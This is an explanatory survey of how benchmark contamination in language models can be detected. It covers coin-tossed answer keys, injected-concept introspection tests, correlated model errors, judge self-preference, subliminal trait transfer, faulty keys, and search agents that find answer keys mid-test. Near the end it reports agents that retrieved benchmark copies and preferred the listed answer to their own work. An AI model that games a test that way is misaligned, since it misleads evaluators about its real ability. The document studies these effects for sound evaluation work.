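Training on 700 random calculations raised Qwen's score on 300 others, so a model can practise a kind of question even if the numbers are always new. Srivastava and colleagues count a general method learned from similar problems as genuine learning. That is reasonable if the score is meant to show that the model can solve Sudoku, but less so if it is meant to measure reasoning in general. A developer could also generate millions of practice questions from GSM-Symbolic's public templates. *LPDS* (2026) reuses these templates with longer lists of names and objects but the same number ranges.

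Critics can fairly object that random tasks measure narrow skills, because a program must be able to write the question and work out the answer. This suits multiplication far better than legal advice or experimental design. An evaluator can get part of the benefit by randomising the details of a richer task, as PICARD does with office files. For instance, someone testing a model on accounts could plant an error of random size in a random row. The model cannot have memorised where the error is, although it may have learned how such exercises usually go.

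Drawing the template at random as well would help measure that kind of practice. Suppose an evaluator writes 200 templates and keeps half of them private. If a model scores 90% with new numbers in the public templates and 70% in the private ones, practice may account for the 20-point gap, provided the evaluator split the templates at random. An evaluator can also change the structure of a question. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer, scores fell by up to 65% among 2024 models, which had learned to use every number in the question.

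### Coin tosses in the answer key

Many benchmarks consist of expensive, expert-written questions that no program could generate. For these, the evaluator can randomise the answers. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, ICML 2026) describes a way to do this that lets the creators publish the benchmark with its answer key.

A poster on an earlier version, *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?*, uses the question "What is 3 times 6?" The benchmark's creator adds an instruction to randomly add or subtract 1, so 17 and 19 are both correct. A random number generator picks one, say 19, and only 19 goes into the published key. A model that can multiply can narrow the answer to 17 or 19, but it cannot determine which one is in the key.

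The best score any system can expect on such a test is the test's Bayes accuracy. If each question has L equally likely answers, this is 1/L, which is 50% here. It would be 25% if the instruction were to add 1, 5, 10 or 15 at random. For multiple-choice questions, the test's creator can arrange the options in a circle and ask for a random neighbour of the right one. Creators who don't mind revealing the true answers can instead ask for each answer to be followed by either "apple" or "orange", chosen at random.

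Even a model that always adds 1 will match the key half the time, so a score well above 50% suggests that the key reached the model.

Suppose a model matches 560 of 1,000 answers. A perfect solver without access to the key would match 500 on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8, and would reach 560 or more about once in 12,000 tries. At the 5% level, this one-sided binomial test flags a model with 527 or more matches. The false positive rate is at most 5%, and far lower for a model that cannot solve every question. Each answer had its own coin toss, so the 1,000 questions count as 1,000 independent draws.

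The alarm can miss a partial leak. If a model can solve a share a of the questions and has memorised the key for a random share m, its expected score is

m + (1 − m) × a/2

A model that can solve 60% of the questions (a) and has memorised 20% of the key (m) would score 20% + 80% × 30% = 44%, well below the cap. Without the leak, it would have scored 30%. Doubling the capped score to estimate the model's true accuracy would give 88% instead of 60%. This model would have to memorise about a third of the key to have an even chance of setting off the alarm. For a model that can solve 95% of the questions, a tenth would be enough.

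Ishida and colleagues suggest that a trusted evaluator with some of the true answers could look for partial leaks. One way would be to count only valid outputs, which are one more or one less than the true answer. In the example, the model gives 680 valid outputs in 1,000, and 440 of them match the key. Without a leak, about 340 would match, with a standard deviation of 13, so the leak is now obvious.

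The alarm also detects only leaks of the randomised key. A model that memorised the true answers before the creator added the coin tosses would still score 50%, so capping an old benchmark cannot reveal earlier contamination. The randomised key also makes scores less precise. For GSM8K, it raises the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy from about 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points, so an evaluator would need about six times as many questions for the same precision.

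To test the alarm, Ishida and colleagues trained open models on capped benchmarks. The models' scores rose above the cap and stayed there, and larger models tended to need fewer passes through the data. The researchers also leaked the English version of a test, then tested the model in English, Spanish, French, German, Japanese and Thai. Translation leaves a question's answer, such as 19, unchanged, and the alarm detected the leak across languages. Detection was easier when the language was similar to English.

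Every score on a private test leaks a little information about the answer key. Ishida and colleagues simulated this with evolutionary model merging, in which a program combines several models' weights in many ways and keeps the combinations that score best. The three original models scored about 40% on a capped version of GSM8K. After many rounds, the merged model scored 56.5%, although the program never received the answer to any question. On an ordinary private leaderboard, the whole increase would have looked like progress. Here, the score exceeded the cap, so at least part of the increase came from fitting the random choices in the answer key.

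### A random concept inside the model

The hidden target can also be something researchers put inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations for the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts", asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

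Models are trained on many descriptions of people's inner lives and stories about machines that have them, so they can talk fluently about their "thoughts" without any access to their activations. But if a researcher draws a word at random after training ends, the training text can't indicate which word was drawn. Lindsey used 50 randomly selected words, so a model that always guessed the same one would be right at most 2% of the time.

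With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the word in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 control trials without one, although the actual false positive rate could be as high as 3%.

A random draw cannot settle what these matches mean, because here the experimenter deliberately let the target influence the output. The injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" or "dust". Lindsey therefore injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model would normally answer with "no", and it did not answer "yes" more often. A trial also counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word.

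Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 words on two large open models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in up to 53.9% of the trials with coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right word in at most 13.9%. When it named a wrong word, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. The same model gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they name the right word because the injection makes them more likely to say it. The right word came up much less often when the injection stopped before the answer began.

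The controls also showed a bias towards "yes". At one of the better settings, Qwen3 said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it answered "yes" when asked about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so the bias explains only some of the detections.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a word, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. That result alone is limited evidence against introspection, because the models could choose only between an injection and nothing unusual. But they still failed to distinguish these trials from real injections when "the prompt was manipulated" was a third option. Singh and colleagues could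 not test Lindsey's Claude models in this way, so the result may not apply to them.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives evidence that detection involves more than a push towards "yes". In Google's Gemma 3 27B, components in earlier layers respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later components that normally produce the answer "no". The paper also shows why control trials are essential. Before its later training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials that had one, twice Claude's success rate, but also in 42.3% of trials that had none.

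In Rubin, Timmel and colleagues' *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), the model had to say which of nine sentences the researchers had disturbed, so a bias towards "yes" could not help. The base version of OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. But a simple classifier that read the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time, and even with an untrained network's activations it was right 37.2% of the time. Because the information was so easy to recover, a correct answer is weak evidence of any wider ability to inspect internal states.

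### A second model as the control

An evaluator usually cannot randomise a model's ordinary behaviour, so Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) used a second model as a control. They asked models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second letter of the word they would write after "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should predict "u". It might do so because it has some access to what it would write, or by using patterns that anyone could learn from seeing enough of its answers.

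To separate these explanations, Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o on the same examples. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When both models were trained on GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Training on more examples did not close the gap. But GPT-4o did slightly better than Llama, at 76.5% to 74.5%, in predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user.

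*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than a second model does only because the two differ in training data or design. The training that makes Llama write "Fuji" could also make it expect other writers to choose "Fuji", which would make training a shared cause of the output and the prediction. The best control would therefore be a second model that closely resembles the first.

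Binder and colleagues partly addressed the shared-cause explanation by fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. They gave it no examples of predictions about the new behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

Researchers can randomise a behaviour if they create it themselves. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models later reported the weights accurately. They could not have derived random weights from general knowledge, but they may have stored them as facts during training instead of observing how they made their choices.

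### How to make the draw

A random test is only as good as its draw. An evaluator who picks the seed can try several and keep the one that gives the preferred result, and a developer who knows the seed in advance can train on the questions. A draw that comes from outside, after both sides have committed themselves, prevents both. The steps are:

1. *Freeze the model.* The developer fixes the weights, instructions, tools and settings, and publishes a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can find a different file with the same one.
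2. *Publish a hash of the generator code.* The file should also include the scoring rule, the number of questions and the future time of the draw. The hash reveals nothing useful about the questions, but it stops the evaluator from changing the file later.
3. *Take the seed from a public randomness beacon.* A beacon is a service that publishes signed random numbers on a schedule. The evaluator waits for the agreed number and combines it with the hash from step 2.
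4. *Generate the questions.* The committed code and the seed determine all of them, so nobody can replace an inconvenient one.
5. *Run the test.* The model answers every question, and the evaluator publishes a hash of the answers before scoring them.
6. *Reveal everything.* With the code, seed, questions and answers, anyone can repeat steps 3 and 4 and check the score.

For a commercial model, the first step is the weakest, because outsiders cannot check that the developer is running the weights that match the published hash. The seed must also be long enough. A generator that uses 16 bits of it can produce only 65,536 different tests, and a developer who obtained the code could train on all of them.

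A beacon that runs on one machine needs a trustworthy owner, because the owner, or anyone who breaks into the machine, can predict or influence the numbers (*Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness*, 2019). The US standards institute NIST runs a beacon that releases 512 random bits a minute. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) recommends combining this beacon's output with other sources, so that the result is random if at least one of them is. That works only if nobody running a source can see the others' numbers before choosing their own.

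*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol that lets the owner of a private benchmark prove that a published sample of its questions is random. The owner first registers hashes of all the questions with several independent servers. The sample is then selected by a random number from drand, a network of independent operators who jointly produce one every three seconds. The protocol uses the number from two rounds later. Most of the protocol would also work for generating questions.

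Karamuk and colleagues also show how a dishonest owner could get around a fair draw by registering the same questions several times and publishing only the best result. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions are faulty and each draw samples 100. One draw has a 35% chance of missing all the faulty questions, but the chance that at least one of five draws misses them all is 88%. To prevent this, the owner and the auditor in their protocol agree on a name for the audit in advance, and an honest server accepts only one registration under that name.

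The owner could still see an unfavourable sample, blame a technical failure and start again under a new name. The auditor therefore checks the servers directly for what the owner registered, and an incomplete audit counts as a failure. A test with generated questions needs a similar rule, since a developer may be tempted to stop a run that begins badly. Once the beacon publishes the seed, the run should count, with unanswered questions scored as wrong.

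## Models, graders and answer keys that share a source, from 2025

A public seed protects a test only if a program can draw the questions or answers at random. Many targets can't be drawn that way because they are an expert's answer key, the outcome of a real event or a grader's opinion. An output can match such a target without any leak if both come from the same texts, the same model or the same people. Wrong answers are the best place to look for a shared source, as they were with the students who sat together.

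### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

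A question with k options has k − 1 wrong ones, so two models that choose evenly and independently among them agree with probability 1/(k − 1). On Helm, where every question has four options, that is 1/3. Hugging Face's questions have between 3 and 10 options, and over 80% have 10. If pₖ is the share of questions with k options, the chance baseline is

Σ pₖ / (k − 1) = 0.127

The average pair actually agreed on 42.3% of its joint errors on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm.

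This baseline is too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose two unrelated models, when wrong, each choose the most tempting of three wrong options 70% of the time and the others 20% and 10%. They will agree on 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of their joint errors. The common cause is then the tempting wrong option in the question, so the agreement is not evidence about how the models were trained.

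Differences between pairs are more informative. On Hugging Face, two models from the same developer agreed on 6.6 percentage points more of their joint errors than other pairs did, and two with the same base architecture agreed on 7.6 points more. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a larger effect. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more often than two average models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the questions, some 3,100, and gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models, but tempting wrong answers can't explain agreement that close, and a common origin is very likely.

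Faulty answer keys may explain the effect of accuracy. Both leaderboards used questions from MMLU or its successor, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. As models improve, correct answers marked wrong by a faulty key make up a larger share of their recorded mistakes, and two good models will agree on those answers.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the three pairs of models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, and they hardly changed when Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose outcomes had probably leaked. Spiro concludes that the models work as "a single oracle with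 noise".

That conclusion is too strong, because the outcome is part of both errors. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and independently name a random probability between 0 and 1. If half the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

The real models forecast better than that, so their forecasts may well have a shared source, but a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82 doesn't establish one. A better test would correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. This removes the correlation due to the outcome, so the two ignorant forecasters would get zero. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, but did not try to separate them.

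*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) made an adjustment of this kind in a study of rough numerical estimates. Fifteen open models answered 529 questions about 350 times each, and the researchers measured errors in powers of ten. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which alone would make their errors correlate. After the researchers removed that trend, two models' average errors on the same question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

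They list three causes that would each produce this: knowledge from similar texts, properties of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key. Their audit counts against the third as the main cause, since it flagged only 5.5% of the questions, and removing those changed the models' average errors by about 5%. They can't separate the other two. Whatever the cause, repetition doesn't remove the error. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced it by a median of 1.7%. Letting copies debate reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so agreement reached through debate is hardly better evidence than one copy's answer.

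### Patterns that the test creates

The way a test is run can also cause correlated errors. When certain questions tend to be answered right or wrong together, researchers often infer that they need the same knowledge. Ali (2026) tested this inference in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, first with single models that each answered the same benchmark 30 to 100 times. A model's knowledge doesn't change between runs, so it can't explain why the model gets two questions right on the same runs and wrong on the others.

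None of 12 runs showed such groups when every answer had its own random seed, but groups appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a seed. To choose an answer letter, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives each letter a stretch of that range. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D equal probability on fifty questions. If the shared seed produces a draw of 0.3, it falls in B's stretch (0.25 to 0.5) on all fifty, so the model gets the questions whose answer is B right and the rest wrong. Sharing worked examples had a similar effect, because Llama 3 8B tended to copy the letters of the examples' answers.

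Ali then gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their results was a preference for certain letters. It depended mainly on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which answered A in 81% of its replies and so seems to know the answer when A is correct. To separate letter preference from knowledge, Ali rotated the options so that each right answer appeared once at every letter. If the pattern reflected gaps in knowledge, it should have stayed with the same questions, but it moved with the letter.

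A stricter scoring rule removes most of the problem. If a question counts as correct only when the model is right in all four rotations, a model that guesses with fixed letter probabilities a, b, c and d passes with probability a × b × c × d. Since the four add up to 1, the product is at most (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, whatever letters the model prefers. Under this rule the remaining pattern was barely significant, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 against two models of skill. It disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each set of near-duplicates, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The near-duplicates share a source, but Ali did not test whether shared gaps in knowledge, contamination or something else makes them fail together.

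Ali recorded only whether answers were right, so these results don't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that models choose the same wrong option. A letter preference could inflate that agreement too, but *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) suggests it isn't the main cause. On a test about images, pairs of models chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers then shuffled the pairing, comparing one model's answer to a question with the other's answer to a different question. This preserved each model's letter preference, but agreement fell to 26% or 27%.

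### When the grader is a relative

Essays and advice have no fixed answer key, so developers often have a second model judge the answers, and its verdict becomes the target. Kim and colleagues tested this on questions whose answers they knew. Judges inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own developer. Judges also scored stronger models too low.

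Choosing a judge from a different family helps less than one might hope. Suppose two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims put to them, and their errors have correlation r. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that the share of false claims both accept is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 3.3%, while lowering both error rates to 7% instead reduces it to 2.8%. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using classifiers that read the models' activations. The measured rate of joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with a second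 kind of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the students' answers, in pairs, on two standard sets of open-ended questions.

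For each student, let a be its win rate with its own teacher as judge and b its win rate with the rival's teacher. The bias is the amount by which a exceeds the average of the two, as a share of that average:

bias = (a − b) / (a + b)

The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' biases. If each student wins 60% of contests when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%. A difference in quality alone doesn't raise the score, since a better student should win under both judges.

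With Mistral-7B as the student, the bias score was 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini were both teachers and judges. It was 19.3% to 22.3% when a new student learned from a model that had itself learned from the judge. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the teachers (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and to 2.8% with the more distant GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. This decline is the best evidence that relatedness between teacher and judge causes the bias, although the last two judges were also weaker models.

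GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with the other. These low scores could mean that neither judge was biased, or that they have the same preferences and favour both students equally. Both judges' pairings with Gemini gave high scores, which fits the second explanation. Testing this would require a judge related to neither model, preferably a person.

The judges did no better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to recognise their own students' answers, so asking them would not have exposed the bias. A small trained classifier, however, told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Much of the bias came from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% (with a newer Gemini as judge). Mathematics questions showed the least bias, as one would expect where a judge can check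 the result.

The judges in this study are old, but models' related tendency to prefer their own answers has persisted. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models released up to September 2026. Most had faded, but this self-preference was one of only three that had grown stronger.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Preference leakage depends partly on style, which is visible, but in subliminal learning a model acquires a trait from text unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers, then train a student, another copy of the same original model,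 on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training.

Searching the training data for cats would not reveal this trait. Cloud and colleagues' explanation, summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), is that the teacher and student start from the same weights, so learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student towards the teacher in other respects. A student with different starting weights can learn the same numbers through different weight changes, which may not affect its preference for cats.

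The natural control is therefore a student unrelated to the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo and Qwen models on each other's number lists, for three animals, and found no transfer. After training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo, Qwen named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million lists written by a cat-loving Qwen model and found a small effect. A Llama student named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterward, while a Qwen student trained on the same lists reached 57% to 80%. Each setting had only one run.

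Tang and colleagues used small Pythia models, whose training histories are public, to find out which part of "the same model" matters. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference:

| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
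| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The medians leave out the runs that failed to beat every control, so they overstate the typical gain. Even so, there were far more successful runs in every row than chance would produce. Shared starting weights are not necessary, then, but they make the effect much larger. (All these models had the same design and training corpus. Pairs of Pythia and OLMo models, which share neither, also showed some transfer.)

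Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that kept each number as common as in the original, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it (8.9% before training). In their tests the effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, though Tang and colleagues did find it in Pythia with full training.

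A student model can pick up a skill from a teacher's answers to unrelated requests, and a skill, unlike a fondness for wolves, changes benchmark scores. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests. They removed anything about counting letters or spelling and trained a student on the rest. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%, so the gain came from the teacher's extra training, not from practice at answering requests. Accuracy reached 59.8% in a variant that trained only part of the network.

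Their second task used a random target. They trained the teacher on 50,000 examples of inputs and outputs from a small neural network with random weights, which turns four numbers into four others. After training on the teacher's unrelated word lists and answers, a student accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs. The teacher accounted for 92%, and a simple linear formula fitted to the examples accounted for 27%. But the student needed the teacher's probabilities for each next word to achieve this. When it saw only the words the teacher had chosen, it learned the format of the answers and nothing useful about the numbers.

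A model may get help with a task from training data written by a related model that had practised the task, even if an evaluator finds no trace of the task in that data. Dubiński and colleagues passed on skills and habits in this way, but they did not try to pass on a memorised answer key, which might be much harder.

### Answer keys with mistakes in them

If a key contains an arbitrary mistake, a model that repeats it has probably seen the key or something copied from it. This evidence is weaker when the mistake is one that models would naturally make. Suppose a model that has memorised the key gives the key's wrong answer 90% of the time. If only 3% of unexposed models would choose that answer, a match favours exposure by 30 to 1. If 60% of them would choose it, the ratio is only 1.5 to 1.

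*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on official texts that had been published with mistakes and later corrected. The researchers wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the two versions and put them to the models without supplying the documents. The models gave neither version's answer in 57% of replies. In the other 127 replies, they gave the mistaken version's answer 57 times (45%). That rate was 53% for mistakes about what a rule covers and 32% for mistakes in details such as values and cross-references.

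In one case, all five models said that a food packaging test was not mandatory, as the faulty text did. This is weaker evidence of exposure to that text than it looks, because a model that guesses has an even chance of giving that answer, and five models that all tend to guess "no" provide little more evidence than one. Agreement on a wrong number that nobody would arrive at independently would be much stronger evidence. Even then, exposure to a faulty law or textbook is a shared cause if the evaluation's author relied on the same edition.

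When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December 2026 study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these questions, and the other six remain unresolved. Of those 63, the models' answer was right on 61, one question had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a third answer on the other.

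One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. In the answer key, both fall. The models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase raises domestic spending by as much as it lowers net exports.

The models were clearly not reciting the published key on these 69 questions. But Yue and Vance selected these questions because the models disagreed with the key, so, as with the disputed word-sense labels, this doesn't rule out exposure elsewhere. The models all agreed on a different answer for only 34 of the 85 wrong keys that an earlier expert review had found, so the method would have missed 60% of them. On each of the other 51, at least one model gave the key's answer or a third answer. Counting how often each model chose the key's wrong answer on those 51 would be a useful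 test for exposure, provided someone could estimate how often a model that had never seen the key would choose those answers.

Unanimity is much less reliable on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each of many medical questions. On three common tests, 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. On MedXpertQA, a much harder test, all eight answers agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. These errors cover 23% of the whole test, more than mistakes in the key could plausibly explain.

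The difference from MMLU follows from Bayes' rule. If 5% of a test's keys are wrong and strong models unanimously find the right answer in 40% of those cases, they will correctly disagree with the key on 2% of all questions. If they also share a mistake on 0.2% of questions, about 91% of their unanimous disagreements with the key are correct, as on MMLU, but if they share a mistake on 20% of questions, the figure falls to about 9%.

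Someone therefore has to check the disputed keys, and the choice of checker matters. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical questions without seeing how any model had answered them, and a second reviewer tried to defend the published key against each objection. On 94 questions, all 12 models were marked wrong and at least eight of them gave the same answer. The objection to the key survived on 59 of these. Hiding the models' answers kept the auditor from copying them, but as a language model it could still make the same mistakes. People with independent expertise are a safer check. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspect science questions by hand and found independent support for a wrong key in only one.

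Wrong answer keys also distort comparisons between models. Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K, and second after researchers revised the faulty questions. A model that had memorised the old key would have benefited from the faults. If 5% of keys are wrong, a solver that always gives the true answer scores 95%, and a score well above that suggests exposure to the key. CapBencher's coin tosses use the same principle, but here the evaluator has to know which keys are wrong, and some of the wrong answers may be easy to reach by mistake.

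### Cursor's codebase in Grok 4.5

Sometimes the organisation that builds a benchmark also trains the model. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built the benchmark CursorBench and developed Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI. Cursor added the model to its documentation on 8 July 2026 (Tech Dev Notes, *Cursor Docs*, 2026). It disclosed in a footnote to its announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. "The exact impact is unclear," it added. Cursor left CursorBench out of the announced results, removed the snapshot from the training data for future models and began a larger update of the benchmark.

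Cursor did not say whether the snapshot contained finished solutions to the benchmark's tasks or only the surrounding code. If it contained solutions, the target leaked. With only the surrounding code, Grok 4.5 would have had the advantage of already knowing the project, which is a shared cause. That familiarity is useful to Cursor's own engineers, but it is little evidence of how the model would do on anyone else's code.

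To measure the effect, Cursor could compare Grok 4.5 with an otherwise identical model trained without the snapshot, but this would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to write new tasks for the same codebase and for an unfamiliar one, then check whether Grok 4.5's lead over other models is smaller on the unfamiliar codebase. Later scores, such as the 48.6% Cursor reports for Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1, can't be used to measure the effect because both the model and the test had changed.

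Removing the snapshot doesn't remove every common source either. Grok 4.5 also trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, much of it from developers working with Cursor's agents. If CursorBench's tasks resemble that work, the company's models will have trained on more material like the test than its competitors' models have, even if the data contains no CursorBench solutions.

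## Answers an agent can reach during the test, from 2025

A model that can search the web or run programs may find a benchmark's answers while it takes the test, even if the benchmark was kept out of its training data. Freshly drawn questions don't prevent this if the agent can open the file that holds their answers, so the answer key also has to be inaccessible to the agent.

### Benchmark copies on Hugging Face

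In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often search agents come across the tests they are taking. They gave three public benchmarks to three agents from the company Perplexity and recorded every page the agents retrieved. They flagged a question if one of those pages was on Hugging Face and had the benchmark's name in its address. The agents retrieved such a page on about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts. The share was about 1% for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 2% to 4% for GPQA. In some logs, the agent mentioned the dataset in its reasoning and preferred the listed answer to its own calculation.

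HLE and GPQA restricted access to their files and put canaries in them, but users uploaded open copies, some with the canary removed.

Flagged questions may be easier or harder than the rest, so Han and colleagues ran the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added about half a point to the total HLE score. Han and colleagues argue that 3% of questions can decide a ranking, and give the 2.2% gap between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as an example. Half a point would not have closed that gap, though it could change the order of models with closer scores.

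When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the test, the accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, fell on the questions it had originally found there. Without the rerun, the leak would have seemed harmless, because the agents did no better on flagged GPQA questions than on others.

The 3% figure is specific to these agents and to Hugging Face. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from the site, perhaps because their tools could not read its dataset previews. The check also missed copies on other sites, and it could raise false alarms because it looked for HLE by the letters "hle", which occur in words such as "athlete".

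### Finding the answer and needing it

A page about a benchmark does not always contain answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguished pages that only identify a benchmark, pages that contain a question's text or source, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions.

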